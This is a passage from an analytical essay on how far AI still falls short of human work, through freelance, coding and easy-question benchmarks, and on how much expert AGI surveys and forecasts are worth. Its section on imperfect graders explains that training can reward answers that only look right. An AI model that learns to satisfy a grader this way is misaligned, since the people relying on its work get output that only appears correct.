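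P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. AI is unlikely to settle it soon, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In nearly all of these cases, people chose the problems and a computer could check the answers, neither of which is true of most paid work.

### Freelance projects and other people's code

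The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is one of the few tests built from work that clients paid for. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects, or about six of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about a hundred, in November 2026. The same comparison gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though that model had just solved nearly all of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

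A human freelancer might not score close to 100% on this measure, so 41.3% does not mean the agents are 41.3% of the way to human performance. If a second freelancer of equal skill redid every project and evaluators never called a tie, that freelancer would beat the original only half the time. Evaluators do accept results of equal quality, so a human would probably score well above 50%. However, professionals who fall short of a rival usually still deliver something the client can use, while many of the agents' failures in the original study were incomplete or damaged files.

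The index also leaves out much of what makes a job messy. The brief is complete from the start, and the agent doesn't have to ask the client what they meant or work out that the client wants the wrong thing.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a similar test to software. It grades each change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, whereas older coding benchmarks mostly counted a change as correct if it passed a set of automated tests. A change that works perfectly can still fail, for example because it duplicates existing code or makes the program harder to alter later. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, and without a human score on the same tasks it is hard to say how far 49.1% is from what an experienced programmer would score.

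Both results are evidence against the idea that current methods can't do open-ended work at all, and equally against the idea that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can do whatever a competent office worker can.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* and looked for the simplest things that models get wrong. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had already failed. They tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

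A stricter score counted a question as passed only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants. The average for the same five fell to 86%. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. At that rate, it would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice when they have misread a clock or miscounted the chairs in a photograph.

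Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. This is probably because reasoning can only work with what the model took from the image. If the model didn't register that two lines cross, reasoning for longer won't recover that fact. More inference compute is therefore a poor remedy for this weakness, although better training on images might be a good one.

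The exam makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues started from known failures when choosing questions. It still helps explain Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. An editor makes hundreds of small, easy visual judgements, and the finished video suffers if a few are wrong.

### Learning new things

Sutskever and Russell would say that these failures are symptoms of how slowly models learn compared with people. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words, or roughly 3.5 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a small model by today's standards, trained on 400 times as much text.

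How fast a trained model learns something unfamiliar matters more to an employer. Patel suggests measuring how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and he considers this speed one of the clearest remaining differences between people and AI. His more ambitious test is whether a model trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the first of these because its environments are unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on it once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning, which suggests that the gap has nearly closed on small, self-contained puzzles. It also suggests that much of the apparent inability to learn was a failure to remember what had just happened, which engineers fixed without changing the model's parameters. Commercial games are a harder test because they are much longer, run in real time and depend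 heavily on sight.

Evidence on continual learning is much thinner. Most benchmarks can't show whether newer models have improved on GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory, because the model starts afresh on each task. A direct test would be to give a model the same job for six months and check whether it made fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first, as a new employee would. A model might pass just by keeping good notes. If it stopped improving once it had written down everything it could put into words, that would strongly support Sutskever's view that real learning has to change the network.

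AI is even further behind at physical work. Erdil doesn't expect robots to fold laundry at human speed until 2027. Physical skills depend on vision and are slow to practise. If folding a shirt takes a minute, one robot can try 1,440 times a day, while a data centre can attempt and check millions of proofs. Simulation helps, but cloth is hard to simulate. This gap matters mainly for how quickly machines could take over physical work.

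### Why training favours work with a clear score

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so it can be no better than the scoring. A proof checker almost never accepts a bad proof, but a person or model judging essays or business plans will sometimes mistake bad work for good.

The damage this does depends on how hard the task is. Let p be the share of attempts that are truly good, and f the share of bad attempts that fool the judge. If the judge accepts every good attempt, then:

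share of rewarded attempts that are truly good = p/(p + (1 − p) × f)

| Attempts that are truly good | Share of rewarded attempts that are good, if the judge accepts 5% of bad ones | The same share with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 100% |

A grader that occasionally accepts bad answers is good enough for training a model on tasks it already gets right half the time. At the edge of the model's ability, where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, nearly all the answers such a grader rewards merely look right, so the model mostly learns to produce answers that look right. With a perfect grader, the model can still learn from the one success in a thousand. This would explain why models first went far beyond people in mathematics, while in writing they became fluent and then improved much more slowly.

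Slow feedback makes the problem worse. A computer can check a proof in seconds to hours, but a company may not learn for two years whether a strategy was good, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

Developers can improve the judge by hiring experts, writing detailed marking schemes or splitting a large task into parts that a computer can check. Each of these lowers f, but none gets it close to zero for a question such as whether a research project was worth doing.

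### Whether the skill carries over

Even if training works best on tasks with clear scores, the abilities it produces might be useful on other tasks. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. But his claim doesn't cover tasks that are hard to test. Kai Williams acknowledges that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, which could leave machines that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

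The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that skill carries over. No computer program can decide whether an animation or a set of architectural drawings is as good as a professional's, yet AI's success rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five within about a year. Training on code would teach much of what a freelance project requires, such as following a long specification, operating software and checking that the files open. But developers have probably also trained models directly on design and office tasks, using human or automated graders, so some of the gain may not be transfer.

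The most telling evidence on the other side comes from within mathematics, where one can compare how well the same machine finds a proof, which is checkable, with how well it explains that proof, which isn't. Alpöge had written versions of the Riemann proof that ran to more than 250,000 pages, but released only the code because he didn't want to post something unreadable. The brief outline he wrote himself didn't make sense to specialists, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A guide to the proof by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, written with Claude and two other companies' AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

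*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found a related problem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Code can be correct even when the accompanying explanation describes a different argument.

These explanations may improve soon. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared within five days. On the day of his announcement, Alpöge and two colleagues also released a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which they had turned into a readable paper with heavy AI assistance. Tao called it the most "digested" of three results he listed that day, but human authors decided what its readers needed to know.

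Outside mathematics, the pattern is similar. METR's staff had models design tests for them and found none of the tests useful. Mollick got a literature course from a model that was accurate but joyless. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between research proposals, the models did barely better than chance. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They are right about the gap, but models are improving at open-ended work too, as the freelance projects show. Models' skill seems to transfer fairly well to carrying out tasks that someone else has defined, but poorly to deciding what is worth doing or noticing that competent work is dull.

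### How fast each gap is closing

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | None | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Humanity's First Exam, with consistency required | None | 86% (November 2026) |

Percentages are awkward to compare because going from 2% to 4% is a bigger change than going from 50% to 52%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, are a fairer measure. On FrontierMath, the odds went from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour in 14 months, a 770-fold improvement, doubling about every six weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, they improved about 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling every 11 weeks.

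By this measure the freelance gap is closing very fast, though at only a bit more than half the speed of the mathematical one. If the odds of success kept doubling every 11 weeks, the best model would succeed on 90% of the projects by late summer 2027. Two data points can't establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be hard for different reasons than the ones AI completed first. FrontierMath's scores also come from two slightly different versions of the test. But anyone who thinks AI will still be bad at messy work for decades would have to expect this progress to slow soon.

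No such calculation is possible for the other gaps. FrontierCode 2.0 and Humanity's First Exam are too new to have a history of results. Research judgement has shown no progress on the test by Baig and colleagues, but that test is too small to detect a modest gain. So judgement and lasting learning, the weaknesses that matter most to the claim that something essential is missing, are also the most poorly measured.

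### A better model or a better-prepared one

A score can rise quickly because a model has become more capable in general, or because its developers trained it for that kind of test, which they can do without cheating. If a company's model fails at freelance animation, the company can commission thousands of practice projects in animation. The next model will then do better on the index and on real animation jobs, but it may be no better at organising a conference.

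Models are also sometimes tested on problems they saw during training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, had lost its value partly for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Many of the automated tests that OpenAI examined also rejected correct solutions, so a model that passed one of them may have remembered the expected answer.

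New questions of the same kind can expose memorisation but not narrow preparation, because a model trained heavily on animation will do well on animation projects it has never seen. To detect narrow preparation, evaluators need kinds of work for which no benchmark existed when the model was trained, with results judged by people who don't know whether a machine produced them. If Fable 5.2's successor scores 80% on the Remote Labor Index and does nearly as well on freelance work from unfamiliar trades, the improvement is general. A score of only 30% on the unfamiliar work would mean that its developers have been filling gaps one at a time, as Chollet alleges.

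An AI company could answer the question more directly with an experiment. Researchers would take two copies of one pretrained model and give one of them further reinforcement learning, only on mathematics, code and other tasks that a computer can score. Both copies would then attempt the same open-ended projects. If Sutskever is right, the copy with the extra training would gain little outside the fields it practised. A large gain there would mean that companies can improve their models at law, management and research planning without working out how to score work in those fields.

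## What expert surveys and forecasts are worth

Until researchers run an experiment like that, anyone who wants to know whether current methods are enough has to rely partly on expert opinion. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what their expertise consisted of (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then asked experts for probabilities and checked them against events. Researchers can check forecasts about AI the same way if they include a clear question, a number and a date, but the survey that sceptics cite most often has neither a number nor a date.

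### What the 76% doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, with slightly over 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing robots and other "embodied" AI. If AGI was as popular as reasoning, the 76% represents about 200 people, rather than 361 (76% of all 475).

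The wording comes closest to asking whether scaling alone is enough. Someone who expects current methods to succeed with ordinary refinements could therefore answer "unlikely" without contradiction. So could Russell, who sat on the 24-member panel behind the report and is almost certain that somebody will build AGI. The report's commentary presents the result more broadly, as a sign of doubt that current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the question to language models, although AAAI had asked about all current approaches. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* kept the original wording.

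"Unlikely" could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. The survey result is good evidence that in early 2025 most of these researchers did not expect scaling up current methods to be enough to produce AGI, but it is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Another answer in the same survey now looks wrong. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would come from symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit logic and rules. Neural networks have since solved research problems in mathematics with a far smaller share of symbolic techniques, unless the programs and proof checkers they use as tools are counted as symbolic AI.

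### Fifty years of asking for a date

Surveys of researchers about when machines will reach human-level intelligence date back to at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. Most respondents expected it to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Fifty years later, in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fell short of human-level intelligence, so the majority's forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

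| When asked | Who answered | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, 72 of them from a conference on AGI | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the second from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the third from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The research group AI Impacts ran the last two surveys and published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

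AI Impacts asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so it is a stricter standard than AGI. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts are conditional, like Russell's.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts had widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so most of the change reflected a real shift in opinion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. Both used methods that researchers already knew about, and a forecast that moves 13 years when people see a familiar method work better was not firm. An earlier shift went the other way: in 2019, the year before OpenAI published GPT-3, researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved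 their combined date from 2062 to 2076, although so few of them took part that this could be chance.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than when it asked about every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because a machine that could do every task could also do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the picture each question brought to mind. It also means that a sceptic and an enthusiast could each quote the same survey accurately to support very different dates.

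### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock now works, has tried to do better with its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, in which the same people answer questions every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks. Members of the public also take part, as do "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions.

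The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

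The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

| AGI by | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A headline that gave 2050 as the experts' forecast for AGI would be about seven years too early.

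Surveying the same people again shows whether they change their minds. In summer 2025 the institute asked experts and superforecasters how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Nine months later the average expert's answer had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, though most people's answers barely changed.

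Even a careful panel's answers can be misreported because of how a question is worded. In one early question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But a panellist who felt sure that progress would fall between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress had a 25% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

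Researchers have asked very few people some of the most important questions. In a pilot survey on how much AI might speed up AI research, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters.

### What forecasters predicted, and what happened

Groups of forecasters do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts, lasting from hours to years, on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Nobody has a comparable record for events decades away, because a person's forecast of AGI can be tested only once.

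Shorter-term forecasts about AI are the best available substitute, and plenty of these have now come due.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | The profession is still expected to grow |
| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | It wasn't |
| AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Judged a miss |
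| AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Late: by September 2026 AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies |
| 10% chance by 2027 that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Median LEAP expert, August–September 2025 | AI solved one in autumn 2026 |
| AI will match top human forecasters in 10–15 years | Nate Silver, 2025 | Probably matched them by July 2026 |
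| By the end of 2026, AI will do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | Median LEAP expert, April–May 2026 | METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and four were wrong. The correct one was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The low success rate partly reflects the site's choice of the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to have ambitious deadlines.

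Apart from Musk's, the forecasts that predicted too early a date were about AI replacing people at work, and those that predicted too late a date were about AI solving defined problems. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear answers, and executives seem to have underestimated how much of a job consists of other work.

Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't prove the LEAP experts' 10% forecast wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the top quarter of the 277 experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the bottom quarter 10% or less. Suppose a reader trusted a 50% forecaster and a 10% forecaster equally before the result. The first forecaster considered the event five times as likely as the second did, so the odds that the first is the better guide move from even to 5 to 1, or 83%. That is a big shift from a single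 result, but it applies to forecasts about mathematics, and the 10% forecaster could still be the better guide to law firms.

Many panellists who gave low answers thought the early dates were impossible however good AI became, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Others doubted AI's abilities. One wrote that current models did not seem capable of this kind of creative mathematics "at all", and several thought an entirely new architecture would be necessary. These explanations are more useful than the numbers because they show which beliefs the proof contradicts.

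Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would match them at forecasting. When Silver said it would take 10–15 years, the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In February 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute had made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI catching up with them. By July the institute thought that AI had probably caught up. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, retracted that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

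*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. In spring 2025 the margin had been 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI systems' forecasting skill extends to conditional forecasts. Most forecasts about AGI are conditional, and they are hard to score because a forecast can't be checked if its condition never comes true. It is therefore too early to use AI forecasts to settle the expert disagreement.

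Extending a trend has so far predicted progress better than most people's judgement, at least over a year or two. Even these forecasts often predicted slower progress than occurred, as Cotra's did for time horizons. If β in METR's formula is 1, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to about 10 hours at 80%. The median LEAP expert had expected eight hours by 2030.

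### Forecasters who keep changing their dates

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but progress in 2026 outpaced the group's forecasts. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that better evidence had made it "somewhat more confident". About three months later, the group moved its dates sharply earlier. In November 2026, under the headline *"I was seriously wrong"*, Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

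A good forecaster should change a forecast when the evidence changes, and METR's report on Anthropic was important evidence. But a good forecaster's revisions should also be hard to predict. If the AI Futures Project had known in August that it would probably shorten its timeline in November, it should have shortened it in August. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, and a reader could reasonably expect the next one to go the same way. The group's record doesn't show this pattern clearly, because it includes the slower progress of 2025. The revisions in AI Impacts' surveys and the LEAP panel's forecasts look more like slow reactions.

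Frequent revision also makes a forecaster harder to grade, because each new date replaces the last before anyone can test it, and people remember the version that turned out best. A fair grade has to count every version, including those the forecaster has abandoned.

### Reasons to discount a forecast

Company leaders gain if investors believe AGI is near, and LeCun and Sutskever gain if investors think the rest of the industry has missed something. Other people have stakes too, though usually smaller. An academic who has spent 20 years on symbolic AI has grants and a reputation that depend on it. Safety organisations raise money from people who worry about powerful AI. Russell directs a centre for AI safety and receives philanthropic support for his alternative to neural networks, so his views that AGI is coming and that present methods won't produce it both help his research. This is no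 reason to doubt his sincerity, since people usually choose their work because they already believe in it.

That kind of selection probably distorts surveys more than money does. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the leading experts in AI, while 72 came from the AGI conference, whose participants were also the most willing to reply. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join an AI company or study AI safety, while those who find the idea silly tend to work on something else, and many of them belong to AAAI. Only 21% of the researchers invited to the 2016 survey answered, and nobody knows what the rest thought.

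People find it hard to change their minds after committing to a view in public. An executive who has promised AGI to shareholders can't easily announce that it will take until 2045, and a professor known for calling language models a dead end would have to disown years of interviews. Safety researchers who have warned of imminent danger would look foolish if it failed to appear. Still, Patel and de Neufville both reversed views they had argued for in public. Russell stopped describing AI's usefulness to programmers as doubtful, though he has not withdrawn his remark about a plateau.

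Forecasts are hard to prove wrong when they use vague terms, such as Amodei's "could", Russell's "the coming decades" and the AAAI respondents' "unlikely". Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year includes a number, a deadline and a definition, so events will soon provide evidence for or against it.

Christiano's one in three, Russell's 25%, Erdil's 20% and METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic are judgements, not calculations. Superforecasters also rely on judgement, but they have had thousands of questions on which to check how often the events they give a 20% chance actually happen. Nobody has had that practice with superintelligence. Readers can learn very little from a difference between 20% and 30% on such a question, but a difference between 1% and 50% shows that two people see the world differently.

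### Two forecasts taken apart

Finding out where two people's reasoning diverges is often more helpful than asking which of them is more eminent. In one study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI and had them work through why. Readers can do the same on a small scale with arithmetic.

Imagine two experts, Okoye and Brandt, who are asked about AGI by 2040. Each estimates four things:

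- **I**, the chance that heavy investment continues
- **M**, the chance that current methods with ordinary refinements are enough, if it does
- **N**, the chance that new ideas arrive in time, if investment continues but current methods are not enough
- **F**, the chance of AGI by 2040 if investment collapses

overall chance = I × (M + (1 − M) × N) + (1 − I) × F

| | Okoye | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
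| Investment continues (I) | 75% | 65% |
| Current methods are enough (M) | 40% | 30% |
| New ideas arrive in time (N) | 50% | 40% |
| AGI despite a collapse (F) | 20% | 15% |
| AGI by 2040 if investment continues | 70% | 58% |
| **AGI by 2040, overall** | **57.5%** | **43%** |

Okoye and Brandt differ by at most ten percentage points on each of the four estimates, yet Okoye thinks AGI by 2040 is more likely than not, while Brandt thinks it isn't. Their forecasts are about 14 points apart, and that gap comes in fairly equal parts from I, M and N, with a little from F, so no single argument would make them agree.

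The headlines could be much further apart than that. One could report Okoye's 70% chance of AGI by 2040 and omit the condition about investment. Another could report Brandt's 70% chance that current methods will fall short. Yet Okoye also thinks that current methods will probably fall short, and both experts could have been among AAAI's 76%.

Suppose someone proved that current methods can never be enough. M would fall to zero, Okoye's overall figure would drop from 57.5% to 42.5%, and Brandt's would drop from 43% to 31%. These are large changes, but both experts would still take AGI seriously. A survey about current methods is therefore a poor guide to timelines.

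Breaking a forecast into steps can also mislead. Someone who lists ten conditions for AGI, gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them gets 11%, even if each estimate looked reasonable. The mistake is usually to treat the conditions as independent, or to forget that AGI might be possible without one of them. In this example, success with current methods would keep investors interested, so I and M should be positively correlated.

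### One eminent person, a survey and a trend

For forecasts of the next year or two, a trend deserves the most weight if it measures what the question asks about, because trends have the best record so far. They help much less with a question such as whether AI will be able to run a school in 2035, because nobody has trend data on that.

A survey is most useful for showing how widely informed people disagree. On whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a tenth of LEAP's experts gave a probability of 95% or more and another tenth gave 10% or less, so someone who asked only one of them could have heard almost any answer. Surveys also go out of date. LEAP's experts gave their dates for AGI in spring 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they had already underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics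 and software. Their forecast is therefore more likely to be too late than too early, although the definition of AGI covers every kind of office work, where progress has been harder to predict.

An expert's eminence alone is a poor guide to whether a forecast is right. Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Readers should ask whether the expert would have made the same forecast even if it were false.

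A reader might start from the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the LEAP figures imply, then hear an expert call it nearly certain. If the expert would be three times as likely to say so if AGI were coming by then as if it weren't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a 43% chance. If the expert runs a company that needs investors and would have said it either way, the chance stays at 20%. A second expert who makes the same claim after reading the same papers and talking to the same people adds less evidence than the first.

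By this test, a forecaster's long-held position is less informative than a change of mind. Russell has held both parts of his view since well before the present boom, so readers learn little about the boom when he repeats either one. They learn more from his change of mind in June 2026 about AI's usefulness in research than from his 25% figure.
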